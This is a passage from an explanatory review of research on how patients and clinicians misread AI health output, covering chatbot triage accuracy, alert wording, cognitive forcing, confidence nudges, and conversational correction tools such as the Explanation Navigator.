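The advice itself can still be wrong. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested the health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers collected 960 responses to 60 vignettes, varying details such as the patient's race and access to care. In 52% of emergencies, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, it did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke but worse when the danger was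 less obvious. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI advice for patients, notes that the chatbot also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home. No real patients took part, so the study measured errors in the advice, not in how people read it.

Recent models still do worse when they have to gather the facts themselves. *Hx2Dx* (2026) measures how well models diagnose from a conversation. GPT Luna 6 was right in 83.9% of cases when it received the full case, but in only 47.4% when it had to ask for the information. When it worked from conversations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer among the models, its accuracy rose to 56.3%, so better questions recovered about a quarter of the loss.

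Interviewing helped more in a study with real users. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four interviewed them to gather more information. On average, these four were about 28% more accurate. Their top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in roughly three-quarters of cases, judged against diagnoses that participants later reported receiving from a clinician. The study did not measure what users took from the suggestions.

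Structured conversations can also leave patients feeling better prepared for an appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 802 US adults who used one of two chatbots based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In surveys completed after 460 of the 866 conversations, 73.8% of people who used a chatbot designed to guide their preparation felt ready for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used an ordinary one. Clinicians also rated the guided preparation as more comprehensive. But patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so feeling prepared was a poor indicator of good preparation. The study had no group without a chatbot and did not test what patients had understood.

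One study, by Cotte and colleagues, did find better decisions after patients used an AI symptom checker. It examined patients' intentions and the care they actually sought. According to Cheng's (2026) summary on the medical news site *2 Minute Medicine*, patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. These outcomes are closer to what matters in practice than a diagnosis score, though a dedicated symptom checker may work quite differently from a general chatbot.

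The gap has therefore narrowed where chatbots interview their users, at least in the accuracy of their suggestions. It is much less clear whether people now take more from the replies, because none of these newer studies compared what the chatbot said with what the user concluded. Two findings suggest that users will still have difficulty. In one example from *CARE-Bench*, a chatbot replying to a dizzy user asked for the information needed to judge urgency only at the very end, where the user could easily overlook it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate chatbot answers. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence that improving an answer's medical content can make it less useful to a patient.

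A much larger trial could help settle the question. Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compares people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine. It also compares both groups with their own first guesses and with DeepSeek alone. According to the trial's registry record, 6,360 people had taken part by July 2025, but the results do not appear to be public yet.

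## Preventing misreading when the output cannot be questioned

Readers can ask a chatbot what its answer means, but they usually can't ask the software behind an alert or a printed letter. The people who write these outputs have to predict how readers will misread them and guard against it through the wording, the layout or an extra step before the reader acts.

### Why some outputs are one-shot

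Readers can't ask a letter questions. A fixed report may stay in a patient's record for years, and the doctor who reads it may have no access to the software that produced it. Alerts could come with a chat window, but few clinicians would have time to use it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system in which pop-up alerts interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month, taking about 71 hours in total, or just under five seconds each. In an emergency, the patient can't wait for a conversation even if the software allows one.

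Developers can't learn much about misreading from the clicks that alerts collect. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 appearances of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode it 59.6% of the time, most often choosing the reason "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". A doctor who chose this may have understood the alert and doubted the measurement, or may have mistaken advice about long-term treatment for a warning about one high reading.

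An override can also be the right response. *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* reports a trial in 38 primary care clinics, where doctors overrode or dismissed 83% of 2,677 alerts and the alert did not improve patients' headaches. But 46% of the 1,355 patients whose records the researchers checked either had no confirmed primary headache disorder, such as migraine, or were already seeing a neurologist, so many of the dismissals were probably correct.

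### Stating what the output does not establish

A scope statement lists conclusions that an output can't support. The FDA's *Product Classification* for sepsis software states that clinicians should not use the software as the sole factor in assessing whether a patient has sepsis, and that the software is not for monitoring a patient's response to treatment. The second limit is especially useful because a doctor who sees a sepsis score fall after giving antibiotics could easily make the mistake of concluding that the antibiotics are working.

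A good scope statement rules out a conclusion that would change what the reader does. Anna, the pneumonia patient in the earlier example, planned to restart a blood pressure tablet too soon because she believed her kidneys had recovered. The sheet could have said, "We do not know yet whether your kidneys have recovered." A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't identify any particular mistake, so readers can't tell what to do differently.

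Writers can only rule out the misreadings they think of, and each extra warning makes readers less likely to notice the others. The important limits also need to be next to the output, because the FDA's letter about stroke software suggests that providers may not know a product's limits even when its intended use is clearly stated in writing.

### Action first, details later

"Moderate risk" leaves the reader to work out what to do. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with emergency doctors about displays for treating injured children. One doctor responded to "medium risk" by asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Putting the action and its deadline first removes that doubt and helps people who stop reading after one line.

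The remaining information can go in layers. The first might contain the action and any limit that could change it, the second the patient's relevant results, and the third how the developers tested the software. On paper, these could be the top of the first page, the rest of that page and an appendix. The clinicians whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar. Most readers may never open the later layers, so "This software has not been tested in pregnant women" belongs in the first layer if the patient is pregnant, but can go in the third if the patient is an 80-year-old man.

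The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of good-practice principles agreed with the Canadian and British regulators, supports much of this advice. It recommends stating known limits and gaps, arranging information by importance, matching the detail to the audience, and showing warnings at high-risk steps. It doesn't show how many misreadings each measure prevents.

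### Naming a person to ask

Readers who can't question an AI's message can ask a person about it if the message includes a phone number. When health care providers use generative AI to write messages about patients' clinical information, the California Legislature's *California AB 3030 Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024) requires them to say that an AI wrote the messages and explain how to reach a human. The contact can be a health care provider, an employee or another "appropriate person", so it may be someone who hasn't seen the message.

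This mainly helps readers who know they are confused. Anna would have no reason to call, because she had already decided that the kidneys were fine. A more specific invitation, such as "Call us before you restart ramipril, even if you feel well", would also reach people who are confidently wrong.

### Adding a short check

Software can also make readers answer a question before they continue. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. The physicians each read 20 medical histories, with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each one, and had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses. Half the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list.

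The question did not help. Physicians who answered it included the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. The published counts suggest the question failed because physicians often said the right diagnosis was on the list when it wasn't. They said it was there for 87 of the 100 lists that contained it and 64 of the 100 that didn't.

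The physicians had no new information to help them answer, so the check mostly recorded the trust they already had. It also tested their judgement of the AI rather than their reading of its output. To catch a misreading, the check needs a question that can be answered from the output, such as "Does this result rule out a blocked artery?" The software could then correct a wrong answer immediately. But if such a question appeared with every alert, clinicians would probably learn to click through it.

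### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means making people think about a decision before they accept an easy answer. Medicine used it before AI, for example through checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which doctors pause to consider what else could be wrong with the patient. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely assess each explanation the AI gives and instead decide how far to trust the AI in general.

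Their experiment analysed 199 lay people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of its confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
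- They had to choose an answer before seeing it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

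Overall accuracy barely changed, because the forcing groups seem to have accepted correct advice slightly less often. The averages imply that these groups were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, forcing would start to lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. This estimate is rough, but it shows why forcing makes most sense for tools whose errors are frequent or especially dangerous.

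The more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they also tended to do when the AI was wrong, so the design that staff prefer may protect them less, as with the text explanations described earlier. Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others at choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, but it helped both groups by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone.

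A recent clinical test was less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

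Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time after seeing the AI's advice, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their unaided answers had not become less accurate over the experiment, so they were changing correct answers to follow wrong advice. That block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which makes it harder to tell how much the AI's errors alone contributed. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

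Unlike in the nutrition experiment, Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI was 96% accurate in testing, which may have led them to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. No group received a different figure, so the study can't confirm this. But forming an opinion first offers little protection to someone who believes the AI is almost always right.

A physician who answers first can also influence the AI if it is shown that answer. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first and in 3% when GPT-4 answered first.

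### A colour for each recommendation

Software can instead draw attention to the recommendations that most need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberately inserted errors. The design resembled the team's earlier trial, but one group also received a "nudge", a prompt that influences people without restricting their choices. It reminded them of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then gave a confidence rating for each recommendation, with a red, orange or green light.

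Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. If the nudge made no difference in the three cases with correct advice, the gain in the other three was about 15 points. Because the reminder and the lights always appeared together, the trial can't show which helped.

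The trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, explains the colours. Three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings:

- red: below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange: above its usual accuracy but below 100%
- green: 100%

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 95%, 85% and 75% average 85%, which gives an orange light. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 55% average 75%, which gives a red light. If the ratings are calibrated, recommendations with that 75% average are still right three times out of four. A doctor who takes red to mean "wrong" would reject a lot of good advice, so the colours need their own scope statement.

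The main result combines accurate and misleading signals, so it can't show how much harm the misleading ones do. A reassuring colour on wrong advice would probably make the error more persuasive, as seemingly supportive sources did in the CORA study. A red light on correct advice could make a doctor reject the right diagnosis. The registry entry includes a plan to compare the nudge's effect across colours, but this would isolate misleading signals only if the analysis also separated right from wrong advice.

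Misleading signals may be more common in practice than in the trial. One of the three models that rated GPT-5.1's advice was GPT-5.1 itself. It has a reasonable chance of spotting an error that researchers insert into its text, because it didn't produce that error. It is less likely to spot a mistake that comes from something false it has learned, and the other two models may have learned the same thing.

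Withholding doubtful advice has a different drawback. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judging cases that the AI got wrong were right 63% of the time without its advice and 53% with it. When the software withheld advice that was likely to be wrong, their accuracy recovered to 62%, but they missed more diagnoses. Some may have taken missing advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, like the doctor who reads a missing stroke flag as an all-clear.

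### When there is no time to ask

Mastrianni and colleagues tested one-shot advice under time pressure. Thirty-five clinicians trained in trauma care listened to reports on 12 injured children, each lasting about a minute and a half. They had until 30 seconds after each report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a display organised the child's information as it came in, and in half of the cases it also gave a recommendation at the end. The AI was simulated, and a quarter of its recommendations were deliberately wrong.

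| Share of final answers that were right | Chosen during the report | Chosen after the report |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information only | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

When the AI gave both information and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times the odds without AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Information alone made no clear difference compared with no AI, but it was not significantly worse than information with a recommendation.

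The recommendation may have helped less than this suggests. Answers that clinicians chose during the report, before the recommendation appeared, were also more accurate in the recommendation group (64%, against 55% with information only). Part of this gap arises because clinicians who later corrected an early answer are counted in the right-hand column instead. But only 16 answers were corrected this way, which is probably too few to explain the whole gap, so chance may also have contributed.

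In about a third of the decisions, clinicians had finished before the recommendation appeared. The results for the rest were:

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 132 / 203 (65%) | 36 / 71 (51%) |
| Final answer wrong | 69 | 34 |
| No answer in time | 2 | 1 |

Wrong recommendations did less harm than the gap between 65% and 51% suggests. The researchers used them only for borderline decisions, which were harder anyway. Clinicians had also chosen 26 of the 34 wrong answers before the recommendation appeared. Whether the recommendation was right had no significant effect on accuracy.

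Under-reliance was again more common than over-reliance. Clinicians changed only 15 (23%) of the 66 wrong early answers for which the recommendation was correct, and kept 29 (94%) of the 31 correct early answers for which it was wrong. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations. Earlier recommendations might change more minds, but the software would then have less information and make more mistakes.

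Participants worried less about the information display, which one called "pretty objective". But the display showed only what the team had already found, so a clinician could overlook a test that nobody had done. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that displays should also list what is missing.

A study of sepsis treatment also suggests that clear recommendations can be useful even when they are often wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians one of three kinds of advice on six difficult treatment decisions. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those given a less prescriptive kind of advice. Always following the recommendations would have led to the best treatment only 31.8% of the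 time. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite suggestion prompted physicians to reconsider the case. A patient at home would be less able than these specialists to improve on bad advice.

### Rewriting an alert

Suppose a hospital uses the invented sepsis alert from earlier, where about one in seven flagged patients has sepsis. The alert originally reads:

> SEPSIS ALERT: HIGH RISK. Score 72. Consider sepsis treatment. [OK]

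A clearer version might be:

> **Examine this patient for sepsis by 14:35.**
> About 1 in 7 patients with this alert have sepsis. The alert alone does not show that this patient does.
> Uses results up to 14:05. No lactate result yet.
> A lower score later will not show that treatment is working.
> Unsure? Call the sepsis nurse on 4410.
> [I will examine the patient] [Someone else will: enter name] [Already examined] [More details]

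| Change | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| An action and a deadline replace "high risk" | "This is for information, and it can wait until the ward round." |
| "1 in 7" replaces "score 72" | "There is a 72% chance of sepsis." |
| "Examine" replaces "consider sepsis treatment" | "The software has diagnosed sepsis, so I should start antibiotics." |
| The alert gives the time of the latest results | "This takes account of the blood pressure I just measured." |
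| The alert lists the missing lactate test | "The lactate must have been normal." |
| The alert explains what a lower score doesn't show | "The score has fallen, so the antibiotics are working." |
| Specific buttons replace "OK" | "Clicking OK tells the doctor, so I have done my part." |

Readers can call the phone number with questions that the writer did not foresee, and the last button leads to details such as which results raised the score.

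The new version takes longer to read. Someone reading four words a second would read only the first two sentences in five seconds, so those give the action and the chance of sepsis. If every alert in the health system described earlier took ten seconds longer, staff would spend another 148 hours a month reading alerts. The hospital should therefore reserve this format for a few important alerts and remove alerts that rarely help.

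One of the most dangerous misreadings is to assume that a patient without an alert does not have sepsis. This software misses four of every 20 patients with sepsis, and rewording the alert cannot help when staff never receive one. The warning that "no alert does not rule out sepsis" has to go somewhere staff will see it anyway, such as at the top of the ward's patient list.

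## Correcting misreading through follow-up questions

Software that can answer questions can correct misreadings its designers did not foresee. In one experiment, people recognised a chart's limits more than twice as often when a chatbot explained what the chart could not show. But the timing of the conversation matters. In another experiment, people who had answered an assistant's questions before it gave advice spent less time checking that advice and accepted more of its mistakes.

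### How people check that they understand each other

People in conversation continually check that they have understood each other, a process that Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. They compare it to two pianists playing a duet, who have to play the same piece and keep time with each other. Both tasks depend on common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the two people share and have to update "moment by moment".

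According to *Grounding in Multi-modal Task-Oriented Collaboration*, people aim for understanding that is "sufficient for the current purpose", and they give each other evidence of it that varies in strength. Suppose a nurse tells a patient to skip a tablet on the morning of a scan. The patient might keep listening, nod, start putting on a coat, or ask, "So I take it when I get home?" Only the question shows what the patient understood, so the nurse can correct any mistake.

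Software that takes part in grounding has to show how it has interpreted the user, so that the user can correct it. It also has to detect how the user has interpreted its output and correct any misreading. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists AI behaviors that earlier research found harmful to grounding, including giving a single, overly long reply, leaving the person to do most of the work of reaching agreement, and giving only superficial signs of understanding.

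### What nine people read into three charts

The most detailed study of how to correct misreadings involved lay people and credit decisions, not medicine. In the interviews described earlier, Xuan and colleagues showed nine people three explanations of an applicant's low credit score: a feature importance chart, a counterfactual giving the smallest changes that would lead to approval, and response curves showing the effect of changing one factor at a time.

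For each explanation, participants answered four questions: which factors mattered most, whether a particular factor had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant should change. No explanation contained enough information to answer all four, but participants rarely said that information was missing.

Four of the nine people used the feature importance chart to decide which way a factor should move. One reasoned that three factors had counted against the applicant, so their values must be low and needed to rise. But a factor such as the share of available credit already in use can count against someone because it is too high. Seven assumed the factors in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine ranked the factors by the shape of their response curves.

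Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". An explanation leaves out details of how it works, and readers who need those details to judge its limits make their own assumptions instead.

Participants then saw all three explanations side by side, which together contained every answer. This did not reliably correct the misreadings, and sometimes it strengthened them. One participant, who had ranked the factors from the response curves, noticed that the feature importance chart seemed to agree and took this as proof that the method worked. Another found the feature importance chart confusing and kept using the curves for everything.

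An ordinary chatbot did little better. It answered each question with a suitable chart but never explained why the question could not be answered from the first chart. One participant read about feature importance but still preferred to judge importance from the response curves, because they also showed the effect of changes.

Xuan and colleagues cite evidence from research on learning that people often keep a false belief after reading the correct information. Texts correct false beliefs better when they state the belief, explain why it is wrong and supply an alternative.

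### How the Explanation Navigator works

Xuan and colleagues applied that finding in a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator. It responds to each question in up to four steps:

1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide that information.
3. If not, it says why the user's inference fails.
4. It shows an explanation that can answer the question, and says why this one is suitable.

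For example, a user looking at response curves might ask which factor matters most. The chatbot replies that each curve shows the effect of changing one factor, not how much that factor contributed to the current score. It then adds a feature importance chart and keeps the curves on the screen so the user can compare the two. If the curves could have answered the question, the chatbot would have answered directly, without adding a second chart for comparison.

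The second step relies on a written entry for each type of explanation, covering its purpose, how it works and which conclusions it cannot support, so the language model, GPT-5.1, doesn't have to work out these limits itself. Ordinary code calculates the numbers and draws the charts, which reduces the risk of invented results. The model can still choose the wrong chart or calculation. In a manual check of 100 users' questions, it chose a suitable one for 83.

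### Testing it with 316 people

For the online test, Xuan and colleagues gave each participant either feature importance charts or response curves. They also randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of help. The first group saw the chart with a brief note about what it showed. The second also had a chatbot that explained the chart's limits but offered no alternative (steps 1 to 3). The third had the full Explanation Navigator.

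Participants practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two others without the chatbot, so the scores reflect what they had learned rather than what they could look up. They could answer four of the questions from the chart, and for the other six the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of answers that were right | Chart only | Chart and its limits | Full Explanation Navigator |
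|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, out-of-scope questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Response curves, out-of-scope questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The published figures for feature importance are slightly inconsistent. Weighting the separate scores by the number of questions gives overall scores of 44.3%, 61.5% and 71.6%. The full system scores about 27 points higher than the chart alone on both the published and the recalculated figures.

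People with the full system also did better on the questions that the chart could answer, by 12.8 points for feature importance and 13.4 for response curves. This suggests that the chatbot didn't simply teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often, which should have made them do worse on these questions.

Explaining the limits helped, but people still got half of the out-of-scope questions about feature importance wrong, and two-thirds of those about response curves. Xuan and colleagues suggest that these people knew the chart couldn't answer their question but still had no answer. People also rated the feature importance chart as less detailed after learning its limits, an effect that disappeared when the chatbot offered a second chart. Even with the full system, people got more than a third of the out-of-scope questions wrong.

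The test has some weaknesses. The two groups with a chatbot averaged about 16 minutes and the group without one averaged 10, so some of the improvement may come from spending longer with the charts. No group used an ordinary chatbot, so the only evidence that one would not have worked comes from the nine interviews. The instructions also suggested questions to ask, including whether the chart applied to one applicant or to everyone, which was close to a question in the test.

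### When the questions come before the answer

Many AI assistants now ask clarifying questions before they give advice. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects what people do with the advice. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying a car. Half first answered two clarifying questions about each decision.

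Every decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and a preference. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but users could choose to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant's advice met every requirement for one of the three decisions and broke one requirement for each of the other two. Participants could find the mistakes by comparing the advice with the written requirements.

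| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct advice accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong advice accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Wrong advice where the person named the mistake | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood" my needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

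Acceptance of right and wrong advice rose by similar amounts. A rough calculation with the signal detection measures described earlier gives a d′ of 0.56 without the questions and 0.66 with them, so people were barely better at telling good advice from bad. They were more willing to accept advice, with c falling from 0 to −0.38. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant tailored its advice to the answers people gave, while people who answered no questions got options chosen at random. Those people were more likely to request changes as a matter of taste (19% of cases, against 11%), and some of them will have rejected wrong advice for that reason, without spotting the mistake. The gap between 39% and 52% therefore probably exaggerates how many more mistakes went unnoticed. Whether people named the mistake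 is a more direct measure, and it differed by eight points between the groups, which could be due to chance.

Better evidence comes from within the group that answered questions. People accepted the advice 60% of the time and named the mistake 23% of the time when it concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% and 37% when the assistant had not asked about that part. Someone who had chosen to fit the lock themselves might see that choice reflected in the advice, consider the matter settled and overlook a two-week delivery time.

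Zheng and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. The assistant still chose at random for the part it had not asked about, so people may have read that part more closely because it didn't seem tailored to them. The study can't separate the effect of feeling understood from the effect of more personal advice.

### Why the two kinds of exchange act differently

A clarifying question before the advice helps the software interpret what the user means. If the advice then reflects the user's answer, the user has good evidence that the software used it. But this is not evidence that the advice is correct or that the user has understood it.

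Suppose a chatbot asks a patient whether they prefer tablets or injections. The patient chooses tablets, and the chatbot recommends one that interacts dangerously with their blood thinner. A patient who feels understood may not notice that the conversation established their preference but not whether the tablet is safe.

The Explanation Navigator addresses users' misunderstandings of output that is already on the screen. A user's question gives some indication of what they have taken from the output, so the chatbot can correct a specific false inference.

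The two studies also measured different things, which limits the comparison. Xuan and colleagues tested whether people understood a chart, while Zheng and colleagues tested whether people accepted wrong advice, and neither study tested both. A helpful conversation after the output could also make people feel understood and check less, and neither study rules this out.

Bean and colleagues found that patients often leave out important symptoms, so chatbots that advise patients still need to ask questions first. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the software should run extra checks on the parts of its advice that it has asked about, since users may examine those parts least. It could also list the requirements it has checked, so that users don't assume something is correct just because they discussed it.

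### Clarification in clinical software

Clinical studies of clarification have mostly examined how software misinterprets its users' questions, not how users misread its answers. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, studied a tool that lets clinicians search patient records in ordinary language by turning each question into SQL, a database query language. Fourteen physicians tried two versions, both running on GPT-5.4, with the records of 100 intensive care patients. When a question was ambiguous, one version chose an interpretation and explained it, while the other asked the physician what they meant.

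Including sessions from two pilot studies, the conversational version asked for clarification after 40 of 161 questions that health professionals wrote themselves (24.8%), but after only one of 56 that the researchers had prepared (1.8%). A test that used only prepared questions would have missed most of the ambiguity. These rates may differ from how often clarification was needed, though, and some participants complained that the software asked too much.

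In 64.3% of the exchanges, resolving the ambiguity required knowledge of medicine or of the records. One person asked about patients "most recently admitted" to intensive care with pneumonia, without defining "recently". Another asked how many patients had received a prescription for potassium chloride, which could mean that a doctor ordered the drug or that a nurse gave it. A physician who didn't know that the software had counted orders could easily mistake the answer for the number of patients treated. In 36 of the 42 exchanges, only one round of clarification was needed.

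The physicians greatly preferred the conversational version. Ten of the 14 trusted its results more, and none trusted them less. But when the researchers later checked 186 of its results, only 134 (72.0%) were right. They did not do the same check on the physicians' own questions in the other version, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

Conversation also allowed early errors to affect later answers. In about a quarter of the wrong results, the software had carried over an earlier mistake, such as selecting the wrong group of patients. Other errors would have been hard for a physician to notice. In one type, a search for epinephrine also picked up norepinephrine, a different drug. Asking what the physician meant would not have revealed this, because the request was clear.

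*If Only My CGM Could Speak* (Cui, Emami et al., 2026) describes a system that answers patients' questions about data from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn by people with diabetes. Each answer states the period it covers. A patient who asks about "this afternoon" and gets a reply that begins "Based on your data from 12 PM to 5 PM" can check whether those are the hours they had in mind. When the system lacks the data to answer a question, it explains what is missing. For example, if a patient asks whether splitting insulin doses reduces the total dose, it replies that it has no insulin records and suggests reviewing them with a health care provider. With the best model tested, the system correctly judged whether it had the data to answer a question 96% of the time.

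Cui and colleagues also let the system ask one clarifying question. In one case, a user asked about glucose levels "around dawn". Without clarification, the system analysed 4 to 7 a.m. over two months, but the user meant 4 to 6 a.m. on a single day. Across 63 ambiguous questions applied to four people's data, clarification raised the share of correct values by 4.3 percentage points. A simulated user answered the clarifying questions, so the test did not measure whether patients understood the results.

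One of the system's sample replies could even encourage a misreading. When asked how long after eating glucose levels rise, the system reported that a rise began at 9:37 a.m. and added that levels typically rise within 15 to 60 minutes of a meal. The glucose data didn't record when the person ate, so the system could not have measured the delay after breakfast, but a reader could reasonably think it had.

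### An illustration with a sepsis chart

The four steps could also help a doctor who misreads a feature importance chart, although the Explanation Navigator has not been tested in medicine. In a hypothetical case, a patient has a sepsis score of 40%. The chart shows that low blood pressure added 12 percentage points to the score, and the doctor concludes that raising the blood pressure would reduce the patient's risk by the same amount.

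| Step | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the question | The doctor types, "How far will the risk fall if I bring the blood pressure up?" The software classifies this as a question about the effect of treatment. |
| 2. Check the chart's scope | The entry for this chart states that it compares the patient's current results with an average patient's. It can't show the effect of changing a result or giving a treatment. |
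| 3. Say why the inference fails | The software explains that the 12 points describe how the model reached today's score, not what treatment would do. |
| 4. Offer something that fits | The software opens the hospital's sepsis treatment guideline and gives the number of a specialist. |

The reply might read:

> Low blood pressure added 12 points to this score, compared with an average patient. This does not mean that raising the blood pressure would lower the risk of sepsis by 12 points. The score could fall while the infection gets worse. The sepsis guideline or the specialist on 4410 can help you choose a treatment.

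The fourth step needs more care in medicine than in credit decisions. An applicant who wants more credit needs a higher score, because the score decides the outcome, so a response curve shows the applicant what they need to know. For a patient with sepsis, a similar curve would show only what the model would predict at a different blood pressure. Drugs can raise blood pressure without curing the infection, so a doctor who received the curve might replace one misreading with another.

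The software could also check whether the correction worked, as in teach-back. It might ask, "If the score falls after you give fluids, is the infection under control?" and offer "cannot tell from the score" as an answer. Choosing that answer would be stronger evidence of understanding than clicking "OK". The Explanation Navigator has no such step, so it can give a good correction without detecting that the user still believes the original inference.

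### When the user never asks

The main weakness of this approach is that people who see no problem may never ask a question. The doctor in the example might raise the blood pressure, watch the score fall and feel reassured.

The test of the Explanation Navigator avoided this problem by requiring people to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. They asked an average of 11 or 12 in total, so few of their questions were voluntary. More than three-quarters of the questions went beyond what the chart could show. This suggests that many people want information a chart can't provide, even if they wouldn't have asked for it unprompted. However, the suggested questions may have raised the figure.

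Clinicians often don't ask AI systems follow-up questions. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (2026), Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues observed 12 US clinicians working through complex hospital cases with a language model. The clinicians mostly used it to look up facts, such as drug doses. They scanned its answers selectively in 70% of cases and asked a follow-up question in only about 40%. One described skipping most of an answer to find the part that confirmed the existing plan. A clinician who reads this way could miss a warning that the advice doesn't apply to the patient, and would then have no reason to ask about it.

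How clinicians began the conversation seemed to matter. Rahdari and colleagues had five of the 12 write a note to a specialist, as they would in normal practice, and then give the note to the model. The other seven used the model freely. The five who wrote notes checked more carefully whether the reply addressed the patient's main problem, but the researchers did not assign the groups at random.

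The study also compared ways of displaying advice. Clinicians preferred to see all the relevant factors at once and disliked clicking or zooming to find them. Typing a question bothered them less because it left the rest of the information in view. This supports keeping the original chart on the screen during a correction, as the Explanation Navigator does. Voice seemed less suitable for advice because people can't skim a spoken answer or easily compare it with a patient's notes.

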